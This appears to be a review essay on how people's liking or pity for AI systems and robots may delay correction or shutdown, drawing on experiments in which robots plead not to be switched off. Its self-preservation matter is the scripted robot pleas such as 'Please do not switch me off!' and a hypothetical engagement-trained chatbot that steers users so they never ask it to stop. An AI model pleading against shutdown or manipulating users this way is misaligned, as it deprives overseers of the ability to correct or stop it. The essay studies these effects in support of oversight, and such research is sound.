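# Likability as an informal barrier to correcting or shutting down AI systems

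## How liking an AI system could stop people from correcting it

An AI system's likability is how pleasant, friendly and agreeable people find it. Makers of chatbots and robots generally want their products to be likable, since people keep using what they enjoy. But people who like a system, pity it or feel attached to it may hesitate to change it or switch it off, even when they have good reason to and no technical or legal barrier prevents it.

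Overseers need to be able to correct an AI system, for example by retraining it, rolling it back to an earlier version or adding a restriction, and as a last resort to shut it down temporarily or permanently. A language model learns its behaviour from data and feedback rather than written rules, so its developers often discover a fault only once the model is in use. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom in applying good values. A model with slightly wrong values would judge its own conduct by those same values, so the check has to come from outside the model. This is roughly why Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of even its own ethical judgment.

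Most technical work on the subject is about whether the machine will comply. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem as designing agents that shut down on request in the relevant circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as many suppose. However hard it is, the definition assumes that someone will make the request.

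Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include that person in the mathematics. They call a system obedient if it is certain to shut down whenever the human asks. They call the human vigilant if she asks whenever she should:

E[U | I] < E[U_off | I] ⇒ she requests shutdown

Here U is how well things go for her, U_off is how well they go if the system shuts down, and I is the information she has. The expectation depends on how the system will actually behave, so she can fail the condition because she doesn't know enough as well as because she is reluctant. Carey and Everitt prove that if shutting the system down also leaves her no worse off than a neutral baseline, the expected outcome for her is at least neutral. The proof fails without vigilance, no matter how obedient the system is. Their running example is a highly competent future chatbot that is trained with rewards for the time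 a person spends talking to it, and that might steer the conversation so that she never asks it to stop.

A technical barrier prevents an overseer from carrying out a decision to correct or shut down an AI system, for example because the system ignores the command or a copy keeps running elsewhere. A legal barrier removes her permission, as when a contract obliges a company to keep a service running. An informal barrier is a social, emotional or commercial obstacle to a decision she has both the power and the right to make. Legislation can secure the power to intervene. Under the EU AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* as of July 2026), providers must design high-risk systems so that human overseers can override an output, decline to use the system, or halt it with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias,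 the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article does not address overseers who understand all this but are still reluctant to stop the system.

Kim, in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, finds a similar gap in two proposals for governing AI. Both assume that the human operator stays emotionally and cognitively stable through long contact with the system. Kim believes that such contact is already changing people measurably, but the evidence is a cross-sectional survey of 301 American adults. Each person was questioned only once, so the survey cannot show that anyone changed.

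### Four routes

Liking an AI system could weaken oversight most directly by making someone hesitate to turn it off. Suppose a manager tells a care worker to turn off a companion robot that has been giving residents the wrong times for their medicine. The robot has been cheerful company for a year, so when it asks her to wait, she leaves it on until the end of her shift.

Users can also pressure a provider to reverse a decision, even though they don't control shutdown themselves. They can complain in public and cancel their subscriptions. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a devoted following, within days of removing it.

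Liking an AI system may also keep people from noticing that it needs correcting. A hospital might ask a doctor to check an AI assistant's summaries of patient records. She might compare each summary with the notes if the assistant is curt, but skim if it is warm and thanks her for her care. If she then misses a dangerous summary, nobody will correct the system because nobody will know there is a problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what can go wrong when people attribute human feelings and character to these systems, lists both emotional over-attachment and poorly scrutinised outputs among the risks. That does not settle whether the attachment causes the poor scrutiny. If it does, it weakens oversight in two ways. By Carey and Everitt's definition, an overseer who knows little can still be vigilant, but only by asking for shutdown more often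 than she needs to. The doctor who skims knows less about the system and also asks for shutdown less often.

Users' affection for an AI system can also give its provider a financial reason not to correct it, even if nobody at the company feels any affection for the product. For example, a company that sells a companion app might postpone a new safety restriction after finding that it makes the characters colder and that customers leave colder characters. In practice, this motive will be hard to separate from pressure by users, since a provider listens to angry customers partly because they pay.

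### The media equation

The usual explanation for why people might be reluctant to correct a machine is the media equation, the theory that "media equal real life". *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) bases this theory on thirty-five studies. In the experiment the book treats as its prototype, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when a different one did, much as people praise a talk more when the speaker asks about it than when someone else does.

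Reeves and Nass explain this by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the social response became automatic, and people now have it toward machines too. They can have it without believing that the computer has feelings. Reeves and Nass use the word "anthropomorphism" only for that mistaken belief, which they think is rare. People can reason their way out of the response, but this takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or distracted. An overseer at the end of a long shift may therefore struggle to do it.

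Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, applied the theory to switching a robot off. People don't switch off a human partner when a conversation ends, so those who respond to a robot as a partner should be reluctant to switch it off, and more so if it has talked about itself or objects to being turned off. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had already appealed to the rule that one good turn deserves another, by which a robot that has helped you in a game deserves some consideration. They add that switching a robot off is only a bad turn if the robot seems to some degree alive, so perceived animacy (how alive a system seems to the person dealing with it) may matter more than charm.

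People can respond this way even to a robot without a face. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had forty students sort screws beside an industrial robot arm that appeared to take an interest in their work, and then switch it off. When the motors cut out all at once, most students who saw this spoke as if the arm had died. When the arm first folded slowly in on itself, most said that it had gone to sleep, and students rated it as more likeable. But the study measured how students interpreted the shutdown afterwards, and doesn't show that anyone would refuse to switch the arm off.

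The strong form of the theory, also called CASA ("computers are social actors"), has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The original comparison involved 20 people and produced average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Heyselaar tested 132 people and got 5.7 on both. One reading is that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. Heyselaar also concedes that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues than desktop computers. That is plausible, but if novelty produces the effect, people's reluctance to switch off a chatbot should fade as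 chatbots become ordinary.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies comparing how people deal with an artificial partner and with a human partner who performs equally well. People were less generous to the artificial partner, showed less moral concern for it and liked it less, but they relied on it about as much as on the human. *One size fits all*, which adapted a test of everyday considerateness for use with robots, also found people less considerate towards robots than towards humans.

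I would not conclude from this that the worry is idle, because the results bear on the four routes unequally.

People feel less moral concern for machines than for other people, but they trust both about equally. Moral concern leads a worker to spare a pleading robot, while trust leads a doctor to skim an AI system's output. On this evidence, inattention seems more likely than mercy to stop people from correcting an AI system. The pooled studies stop in 2024, however, and their evidence is indirect because they compare machines with humans rather than pleasant machines with unpleasant ones.

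### Rival explanations

People may leave a system running for reasons that have little to do with liking it. The most serious alternative explanation is that they find it useful. In Bartneck and colleagues' experiment, both the quality of the robot's advice and its manners affected how long people hesitated. A user who protests at the loss of a chatbot may simply have built her work around it, and she may be right to protest. On Carey and Everitt's definition, a vigilant overseer need not ask for shutdown when it would do more harm than letting the system continue. An equally good replacement should satisfy a user who relied on the chatbot for work, but it should do much less for one who misses a companion.

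Habit can also be mistaken for liking. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people who supervise a reliable automatic system come to overtrust it and lose their sensitivity to warning signs, until supervision becomes a formality. To an observer, this looks just like the doctor's skimming, but it could happen with a system that nobody likes.

People also give reasons other than liking for not switching off a robot. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, some participants left a small humanoid robot, a Nao, switched on after it begged them to. Among those who did switch it off, how likeable they found the robot did not explain how long they hesitated. Most of those who left it on said they pitied it or respected its wishes, but a few were curious whether it would keep interacting with them, a couple were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Surprise and curiosity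 should wear off by the third or fourth plea, and clear instructions should address the fear of making a mistake. Even pity is not quite the same as liking, since people can pity a creature they find tiresome.

Finally, people resent losing a choice. Psychologists call the motivation to resist such a loss reactance. A user may hardly think about an old model until the company removes it, and then want it back because it is gone. If the company restores the model, she may seldom use it, so usage after a restoration is better evidence of attachment than the number of complaints before it.

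### The ideal test

A test that could separate these explanations would randomly assign people to one of two systems that do the same work equally well, differing only in how pleasant they are. After some weeks of use, each system would develop a real fault, and someone with authority would tell its users to shut it down and explain why. Researchers would record how many people refused, how long the others delayed, and how many later brought the system back. Either both systems would object in the same words or neither would, because a plea from only one would add pity and surprise to any effect of its pleasantness.

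Some robot experiments come close to testing whether liking a system stops people from correcting it. Bartneck and colleagues varied the robot's agreeableness separately from its intelligence, but gave people no fault to act on. Horstmann and colleagues told participants only that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to, so those who left it on were not disobeying anyone. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) set a robot's request against a human's, which is much closer to a failure of oversight. According to Oberlender and Erel's summary, people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to do as the robot asked, but a positive attitude towards robots in general is different from liking a particular robot.

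The outcome a study records also matters. Every participant in Bartneck and colleagues' analysis switched the robot off, and the slowest group took 34.5 seconds on average. That delay hardly matters with a chatbot that gives bad advice, though it might with a machine that is about to hurt someone. Bartneck and colleagues used the delay to gauge how alive the robot seemed, not to measure loss of control. When a company reverses a decision to shut a system down, the system may keep running for months, for everyone who uses it. The people involved have had time to think, and they face pressures from publicity and revenue that a student alone with a robot does not. An automatic social response might explain the participants' delay, but it cannot by itself explain a company's reversal.

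The reason for the decision also matters. Retirement is a provider's withdrawal of a model from a service, often because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. The provider may keep the model's files, which lets it reverse the retirement later. Users who fight such a retirement are making an ordinary customer complaint, and a provider that gives in may lose only money. A safety shutdown responds to a fault, and a provider that gives in leaves that fault in place. The motives can overlap, since a company may retire a model partly for its cost and partly for its behaviour but publicly mention only one. Still, a provider that restores a model it retired for business reasons shows only that users can persuade it to reverse a business decision. Only a case with a stated safety reason can show whether users would still object, and whether the provider would still give in, after it had told them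 the model was dangerous.

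## The 2007 iCat experiment: everyone switched off the pleading robot, some more slowly

Bartneck and colleagues ran the experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology. Each participant spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with an iCat, a talking robot 38 centimetres tall with a cat-like face. They played as partners, with the robot suggesting colours as the participant tried to find a hidden combination on a laptop. An experimenter in another room operated the robot according to a script.

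The researchers varied the robot's intelligence and agreeableness. The intelligent robot gave good suggestions and the unintelligent one gave poor ones. The agreeable robot asked politely if it could make a suggestion, while the other insisted it was its turn. Combining these traits made four groups.

Before the game, participants read that its purpose was to develop the robot's personality, and that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, erasing its memory and personality forever. After the eight minutes, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The robot immediately begged to stay on: "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants had to turn a dial to switch it off. The robot's speech slowed as they turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back. Bartneck and colleagues compare this to the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which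 the computer HAL sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly as an astronaut disconnects it. The paper takes its title from that song.

The researchers recruited 49 people, most of them connected with the university. They dropped the first seven because a software error kept giving them the same puzzle, and four more because of procedural irregularities. One of those four had switched the robot off before anyone told him to. The remaining 38 all switched the robot off. The times below run from the experimenter's instruction until the dial was fully off. The standard deviation measures how much individual times varied around the group's average.

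| Robot | People | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, agreeable | 8 | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| Intelligent, not agreeable | 8 | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| Unintelligent, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Unintelligent, not agreeable | 11 | 11.8 | 6.1 |

The robot's agreeableness (F(1,34) = 6.52, p = .015) and intelligence (F(1,34) = 4.21, p = .048) both had a statistically significant effect on how long participants took to switch it off. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect, so the result for intelligence only just passes the usual threshold of .05. There is no firm evidence that agreeableness mattered more when the robot was intelligent. On average, it added 19 seconds for the intelligent robot and 6 for the unintelligent one, but the test for this interaction was not significant.

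The groups are so small that one person taking a minute longer raises the average of a group of eight by 7.5 seconds. Across both levels of intelligence, the published figures imply that agreeableness added about 12.6 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.6 to 22.6. The standard test assumes that times vary about equally in every group, but here they varied much more in the agreeable groups. A test without that assumption, using the same figures, gives a p-value of about .03 for agreeableness and about .07 for intelligence. The effect of agreeableness therefore looks somewhat more robust than that of intelligence, though Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat all the results "with great care".

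### What the delay measured

The robot pleaded with all four groups, so the experiment cannot show whether pleading slows people down. Testing that requires a comparison with a robot that stays silent, which the later Nao experiment included. The iCat experiment also cannot show whether the warning about the robot's memory had an effect, because everyone read it.

The measured delay also included the time the robot spent pleading, so some of it must be time people spent listening. In the GBH radio report *No Mercy for Robots* (2013), Bartneck recalls participants apologising to the robot and explaining that they had to switch it off, and then still not doing it. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of the delay came before people began to turn it. Since every group heard the robot plead, listening time doesn't obviously explain why some groups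 took longer. It could if people felt ruder interrupting a robot that had been polite to them. Their hesitation would then come from courtesy rather than mercy, and might last only until the robot stopped talking.

Bartneck and colleagues' own explanation is that the robot seemed alive. In the published version, they also consider that people may have hesitated because they thought the intelligent robot was more expensive, as they would hesitate longer to smash a Fabergé egg than a chocolate egg. They reply that anyone about to kill a living thing, such as a horse, worries about taking a life before worrying about the money. This is reasonable, but it only answers the objection if participants saw the robot as alive, and nobody had asked them.

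*Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) used the same game, plea and dial to compare the iCat with Robovie II, a taller robot with arms. It also asked participants how intelligent and alive the robot seemed, and those who found it more intelligent tended to find it more alive. That correlation supports the first step of the 2007 argument, that a more intelligent robot seems more alive. The second step, that people are slower to switch off a robot that seems more alive, needs separate evidence.

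It is also unclear whether the delay had much to do with liking. In the 2007 questionnaire, people rated how much they agreed with the statement "I liked playing with the robot". Those who played with the unintelligent robot agreed more (about 5.3 on average, against 4.4), yet they switched it off faster. Whether the robot's manner was agreeable made no significant difference to the answers. However, the statement was about playing rather than about the robot, and poor advice made the game harder, which some people may have enjoyed. The questionnaire also included a scale from unfriendly to friendly, but only as filler, and Bartneck and colleagues report no results from it. An agreeable manner probably slowed people down, but there is no direct evidence that it did so by making them like the robot more.

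Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people what went through their minds during such a delay. Participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes drawing Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, watching it perform and talking to it about shopping. The experimenter then told them to hit it, stopped each person who stood up to do so, and interviewed everyone. Of the 65 people whose interviews were analysed, only three refused. Thirty said they had hesitated because they were still taking in the instruction, 25 had thought about what the robot cost, and 18 had been distracted by the mallet, which was heavier than they expected. Some had worried that the robot would scream or hit back.

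Sympathy also contributed to the hesitation. Sixteen people felt some connection with the robot, and several compared hitting it to hitting a child or a puppy. Riddoch and Cross also cite an experiment by Darling and colleagues in which more empathetic people hesitated longer before striking a small robot. Being told to hit a robot with a mallet is stranger than being told to turn one off with a dial, so the proportions may not carry over to the iCat. But if confusion and concern about cost can delay people for several seconds, a 12-second difference between groups is weak evidence of affection or pity.

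### Whether anyone was forced

According to Bartneck and colleagues, the experimenter in the iCat experiment had left the room, gave the instruction to turn the robot off over a walkie-talkie and did not press anyone further. Participants could have done as the robot asked and left it on. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* reports this correctly, but two later press accounts describe much more pressure. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says an observing scientist forced all the participants to turn the robot off, and GBH's report says a scientist modelled on Milgram's authority figure made clear that they needed to do it.

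However, participants may not have known they had a choice. They had read that they would have to switch the robot off, and Bartneck and colleagues don't mention telling them they could refuse. In the 2009 follow-up, an alarm clock, instead of the experimenter's voice, signalled when to stop playing and switch the robot off. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues write that they never had to force anyone to turn the switch.

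The correction makes the result more reassuring for human oversight. The participants were alone with a robot that begged them to stop, and they all switched it off after a single instruction. If a scientist had stood over them and insisted, we could infer little from their compliance about what they would do alone.

### Shocks and a hammer

In two other experiments by Bartneck's group, an experimenter did stand by and insist that participants continue. Both borrow from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist who in the early 1960s tested how far volunteers would go when an experimenter told them to keep giving a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor.

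Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, put a robot in the learner's place. They told 20 university students and employees that the robot's new learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity. Participants taught it word combinations and raised the shock by 15 volts after each mistake. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms more violently, complained that the shocks hurt and begged them to stop. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts.

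How striking this is depends on which of Milgram's results it is compared with. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the results of the more than twenty versions of his experiment. When the learner sat in another room and did not cry out, 26 of 40 people (65%) gave the maximum shock. When the learner sat in the same room, 16 of 40 (40%) did. The robot sat on the table in front of the participant, so 40% is the right comparison, and Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues use it. *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) compares the robot result with the more famous 65%, which makes the gap between robots and people look smaller than it was.

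Either way, people went further with the robot than with a human learner, and Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues conclude that the media equation has its limits. But their experiment had no human learner, so they were comparing Dutch participants in the 2000s with Americans four decades earlier. Rossmy and colleagues add that people doubt whether electric shocks harm a robot. Someone with that doubt might continue to 450 volts without having to overcome much reluctance.

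Believing that a victim is unreal does not remove the discomfort, though. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated the procedure with a computer-generated woman in virtual reality. Everyone knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, and had been told beforehand that they could withdraw at any time. Of the 23 people who could see and hear her, 12 wanted to stop at some point, but only six did, three of them just before the last shock. Their heart rates rose over the session. Among 11 others who communicated with her only by text, one wanted to stop and nobody did. Counting only who finished would have missed half of the people in the first group who wanted to stop.

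In the hammer experiment, participants had to do damage that they could see was real. In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues gave 25 students a flashlight and a cheap, beetle-sized toy robot that crawled towards light. After three minutes, a computer told every student that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said to kill the robot at once, before it could pass its genes on to the next generation of robots. If the student hesitated, the experimenter repeated that it was absolutely necessary, and would have given up only after three refusals in a row.

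The students damaged all 25 robots and broke pieces off most of them. Many seemed to feel bad. One protested, "This is inhumane!" Another said, "I like it, although its actions are not perfect", an attitude very close to one that might stop an overseer from correcting a faulty system. Almost all the students giggled or laughed towards the end. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants and interpret it as a way of relieving pressure.

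The hammer experiment is a better model of correction than the iCat experiment in one respect, because participants were told that the robot was defective and that its defects would spread. It is a worse model in most other respects, since the robot could not plead and nobody varied how pleasant it was. The researchers did vary its intelligence, and participants hit the robot that followed the light well 3.4 times on average, against 9.6 times for the one that followed it badly. These counts don't show whether participants were being merciful, because people who struck more often did not break the robots into more pieces, and a single hard blow might be either the kindest way to kill a robot or the most brutal. How long people hesitated and how often the experimenter had to urge them would have been the best evidence, but the researchers could measure neither because the camera failed to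 record sound for two thirds of the participants.

In all these experiments, people showed discomfort by delaying, laughing and apologizing far more often than by refusing. Riddoch and Cross's participants gave a reason for this, with 37 of the 65 saying that they did not want to hit the robot but thought it was an essential part of the experiment. An instruction gives reluctant people a reason to act and lets them feel that somebody else has made the decision.

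Milgram's other versions suggest how much the experimenter's presence and direction matter. Haslam and colleagues found that people were less likely to go to the maximum shock when the experimenter was absent or gave no explicit direction. When the experimenter left the room after explaining the task, 9 of 40 people went to the maximum. When participants could choose the level of shock themselves, only 1 of 40 did. People may need less pressure to switch off a robot, since an instruction over a walkie-talkie was enough in the iCat experiment. But overseers often have to decide for themselves that a system should be switched off, and none of Bartneck's experiments tested whether a likable robot makes people slower to decide that.

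## The 2018 Nao experiment: the robot's objection mattered more than its charm

In the Nao experiment, people had to decide for themselves whether to switch a robot off. Horstmann and colleagues invited 89 people to a laboratory at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, where each spent about ten minutes with the robot. Technical problems spoiled four sessions, which left 85 people to analyse, nearly all of them students.

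The experimenter told participants that the study would test a new algorithm for the robot. Participants first planned a week with the robot, showing it cards for activities such as swimming or going to a concert. The robot then asked them to choose between pairs of things, such as pizza and pasta. They believed that nobody could see or hear them during the conversation, and that the cameras in the room were there to catch the robot's mistakes. In fact, the experimenter was in another room, choosing the robot's lines from a script.

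About half of the participants met a social robot, which joked and talked about itself. When someone chose pizza, it said it had once eaten "a pizza as big as me". The others met a functional robot, which was polite but kept to the task: "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue."

After the second task, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The experimenter had pointed out the button for this at the start, along with several other functions, but nobody had mentioned the option of switching the robot off. The robot then stayed silent for 42 participants, while for the other 43 it cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

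Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on (30%), compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent (2%). The difference is 28 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 13 to 43. People were 12.7 times as likely to leave the robot on if it objected, but this ratio depends heavily on the one person who left a silent robot on. If a second person had done so, the ratio would have been about 6. The confidence interval for the 12.7 ratio runs from below 2 to above 90, so the difference is the better figure to remember.

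### What the social conversation changed

The robot's conversational style had no significant effect on whether people left it on (p = .24), and the objection was not significantly more effective when it came from the social robot (p = .46). Electronics360's *Would You Switch Off a Robot That Begs For Its ‘Life’?* (2018) reports that, of the people who left the objecting robot on, eight had met the functional version and five had met the social one. The published averages imply that 22 people heard the objection from the functional robot and 21 heard it from the social one, so 36% left the functional robot on and 24% left the social one on.

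A gap of three people is too small to show that people are more likely to give in to a robot that has been impersonal, as The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) concluded. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 40 points in favour of the functional robot to 15 points in favour of the social one, so the experiment also can't rule out that a friendly manner makes a plea somewhat more effective.

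Style did affect how long people hesitated before switching the robot off. Hesitation time ran from the end of the announcement, or from the end of the robot's objection if it made one, to the first attempt to press the button. The published averages imply the group sizes below.

| Robot | People timed | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, objecting | 16 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
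| Social, silent | 21 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Functional, objecting | 14 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Functional, silent | 18 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

People took 10.0 seconds on average to switch the robot off when it objected and 4.7 when it did not. Most of the extra time came from the functional robot, the opposite of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. However, the standard deviation in that group is larger than the average, so a few people must have waited much longer than the rest. The published test gives p = .004 for the gap between the two objecting robots, but a test that allows for the unequal spread gives about .075. The same kind of test gives about .02 for the effect of the objection across both styles. We can be fairly confident that the objection slowed people down, but much less confident that it slowed them more when the robot had been functional.

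These times also leave out everyone who left the robot on, as well as two people who had misunderstood the announcement or forgotten how to work the button. Those who left the objecting robot on were presumably among the most reluctant, so the average times for that robot probably understate how much reluctance it caused.

### Liking the robot made switching it off more stressful

People who met the social robot did like it more. Horstmann and colleagues tested the effect of this liking with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found no significant effect of conversation style on hesitation through likability, but they did find one on stress. The social conversation made people like the robot more, which in turn raised their anxiety after the switch-off by 0.08 points on a four-point scale, a small effect of about a fifth of a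 standard deviation.

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that likability seems to play no role in how people decide to treat the robot, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The mediation analysis covers only the time taken by people who switched the robot off, and the paper reports no test of whether those who left it on had liked it more. Likability ratings also averaged 4.5 out of 5, which leaves little room for differences. Participants gave these ratings after the decision, so the plea and their own response to it could have influenced them, much as the way the robot arm was shut down changed how likeable students found it in Oberlender and Erel's study.

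The robots that did not object to being switched off are better evidence. People who had just spent ten enjoyable minutes with the social version could have left it on without consequence. Yet 41 of the 42 people with a robot that stayed silent tried to switch it off, and those who had met the social version were not significantly slower than the rest. In the iCat experiment, people were slower to switch off an agreeable robot, but every iCat also pleaded to stay on. Neither experiment suggests that charm delays a shutdown when the robot doesn't object.

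The stress could still matter. People can act promptly and still dislike what they are doing, as in Riddoch and Cross's mallet experiment. Someone who has to shut down a likable system regularly might start putting it off because the last time was unpleasant. The Nao experiment involved only one shutdown per person, so we can't tell from it whether that happens.

Participants also had only ten minutes with the robot, and attachment usually takes weeks or months to build. A plea takes effect as soon as someone hears it, so the experiment tested the objection much more fairly than it tested likability. We can't infer much from its results about someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year.

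### Why the objection worked

Horstmann and colleagues argue that the objection made the robot seem to have a will of its own, which people usually ascribe only to living things. They suggest that people who had had a functional conversation with the robot needed time to make sense of the objection because it clashed with everything the robot had said before, while those who had had a social conversation were already used to emotional remarks. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody measured how hard participants were thinking. Participants also filled in questionnaires about how alive and how humanlike the robot seemed, but the paper includes an analysis of only the likability questionnaire.

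The reasons people gave fit the idea that they were responding to a will or a feeling. Of the 14 who left a robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its wishes (they could give more than one reason). One man explained that fear is a strong emotion and that "as a good human" you do not want to cause it. Another said the robot had been fun to interact with, so he would have felt guilty acting against its will. His remark is only a hint, but liking a robot may strengthen the effect of its objection on some people, even if liking has no effect by itself. An experiment with longer contact could look for this combination.

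Three people said they had left the robot on simply because they had the choice. Asked afterwards whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, participants averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice), and their answers varied widely. Some of those who left the robot on may therefore have believed they were going against the experimenter's wishes, while others may have thought the experimenter had no preference. Participants generally did not find the decision hard, rating its ease at 75 on average on a scale from 1 to 101.

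People with less negative attitudes towards robots took longer to switch the robot off when it objected, while people with strongly negative attitudes took about as long either way. The objection also delayed technology enthusiasts more than others, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .077). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts may have waited out of curiosity about what the robot would do next, in which case their delay had little to do with concern for it. Whatever the motive, this matters for oversight, because people who choose to work with AI systems are unlikely to dislike them.

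The experiment differs from a real shutdown mainly in that nothing depended on the decision. The robot had no fault, the experimenter gave no reason for switching it off, and leaving it on harmed nobody. Giving in to the plea was reasonable, because even a slight chance that the robot minded was enough reason to leave it on. The 30% figure shows that a short plea can change what people do when they have no reason to refuse it, but it is a poor estimate of how many would leave a dangerous machine running.

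### When the experimenter says to switch it off

Őrsi and colleagues had 106 students at the University of Debrecen in Hungary do a short task with a Nao. None had dealt with a humanoid robot before. One group guided the robot across a board of tiles by approving or forbidding its moves. A second group did this while the robot guided them in the same way, and a third described an imaginary journey to it. The experimenter had told everyone beforehand to turn the robot off at the end, which gave them a reason to do it. As they were about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

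Őrsi and colleagues report that 71 people turned the robot off and 35 (33%) did not, with little difference between the three groups. The 33% is close to the 30% in the German experiment, which might suggest that a plain instruction does not weaken a plea.

But the 35 include people who did not refuse and only told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that turning the robot off was safe and would not harm it, and according to the paper's account of the procedure, the robot ended up off either way. An organisation would often want its staff to consult the person in charge when a machine does something unexpected, but this becomes a problem if there is no time or nobody to ask. The published figures don't separate the people who asked from those who refused, so the share who would have kept refusing could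 be well below a third.

The experiment also had no silent robot for comparison. Some students might have hesitated or asked for help anyway, since they were operating an unfamiliar machine that spoke English, a foreign language to them.

Őrsi's doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), compares the delays in the two experiments. His slowest group paused for 45.2 seconds on average, against 14.4 in the German experiment, and he infers that the plea distracted his participants more. The comparison is unfair because he timed the people who left the robot on, and Horstmann and colleagues did not. In his experiment, these people took longer to decide than those who turned it off, especially if they had been supervising the robot. Supervisors who turned it off did so relatively quickly. Being in charge may have made giving in to the robot feel like a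 bigger decision, though it did not make people more likely to follow the instruction.

The researchers also conclude that positive attitudes towards robots made people more likely to leave the robot on, but the evidence for this is weak. People who turned the robot off did not differ significantly in negative attitudes from people who left it on (p = .39). A regression that included all the reliable measures was not significant either. The researchers then tried smaller models and kept the one that fitted best, in which each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of turning the robot off by 1.67 (p = .033). Choosing a model this way makes a chance pattern more likely to look real.

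A separate questionnaire came closer to measuring likability because it asked about this particular robot, with statements such as "I think the NAO robot is very friendly". The final model did not include those answers. Instead, people were more likely to leave the robot on if they reported tension about its request or discomfort in dealing with it. This fits poorly with the idea that they spared the robot out of affection, and better with confusion, which many participants seem to have felt. However, one of the statements about tension was that it had been hard to decide between the robot and the experimenter, and people who had just failed to follow an instruction would naturally agree with that.

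### When the robot has a fault

A faulty robot would give people a stronger reason to comply. *When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 519 people imagined owning a home robot whose manufacturer urgently asks them to reset it because of a defect. The defect might cause only minor errors, but it might also endanger the household. The reset will erase the robot's memories, and the robot pleads with its owner not to do it, appealing to everything they have been through together. Each participant saw one of six pictures of the robot, with a male or a female face that looked human, robotic or somewhere in between.

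Participants rated from 0 to 10 how certain they were that they would deactivate the robot. Hromatko and colleagues focus on what made people more or less willing, but their published statistics imply an average a little over 8, so most people expected to deactivate it. Saying so in a questionnaire is easier than doing it, and because the study had no silent version of the robot, we can't tell how much the plea lowered the average. Still, the result suggests that a stated danger strongly affects people's willingness to deactivate a robot.

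The robot's appearance made no significant difference to the decision. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute minds to things such as oceans, computers and cows, mattered more. Each additional point on its ten-point scale went with a drop of about 0.3 in willingness to deactivate the robot. People who scored higher on empathy expected to feel worse about deactivating it but were not significantly less willing to do so. This resembles the German finding that people who liked the robot more reported more stress afterwards, while liking had no detectable effect on how long they took. However, the two studies measured different feelings in different ways, and participants in the online study predicted their discomfort rather than reporting it.

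### Punishing a robot to correct it

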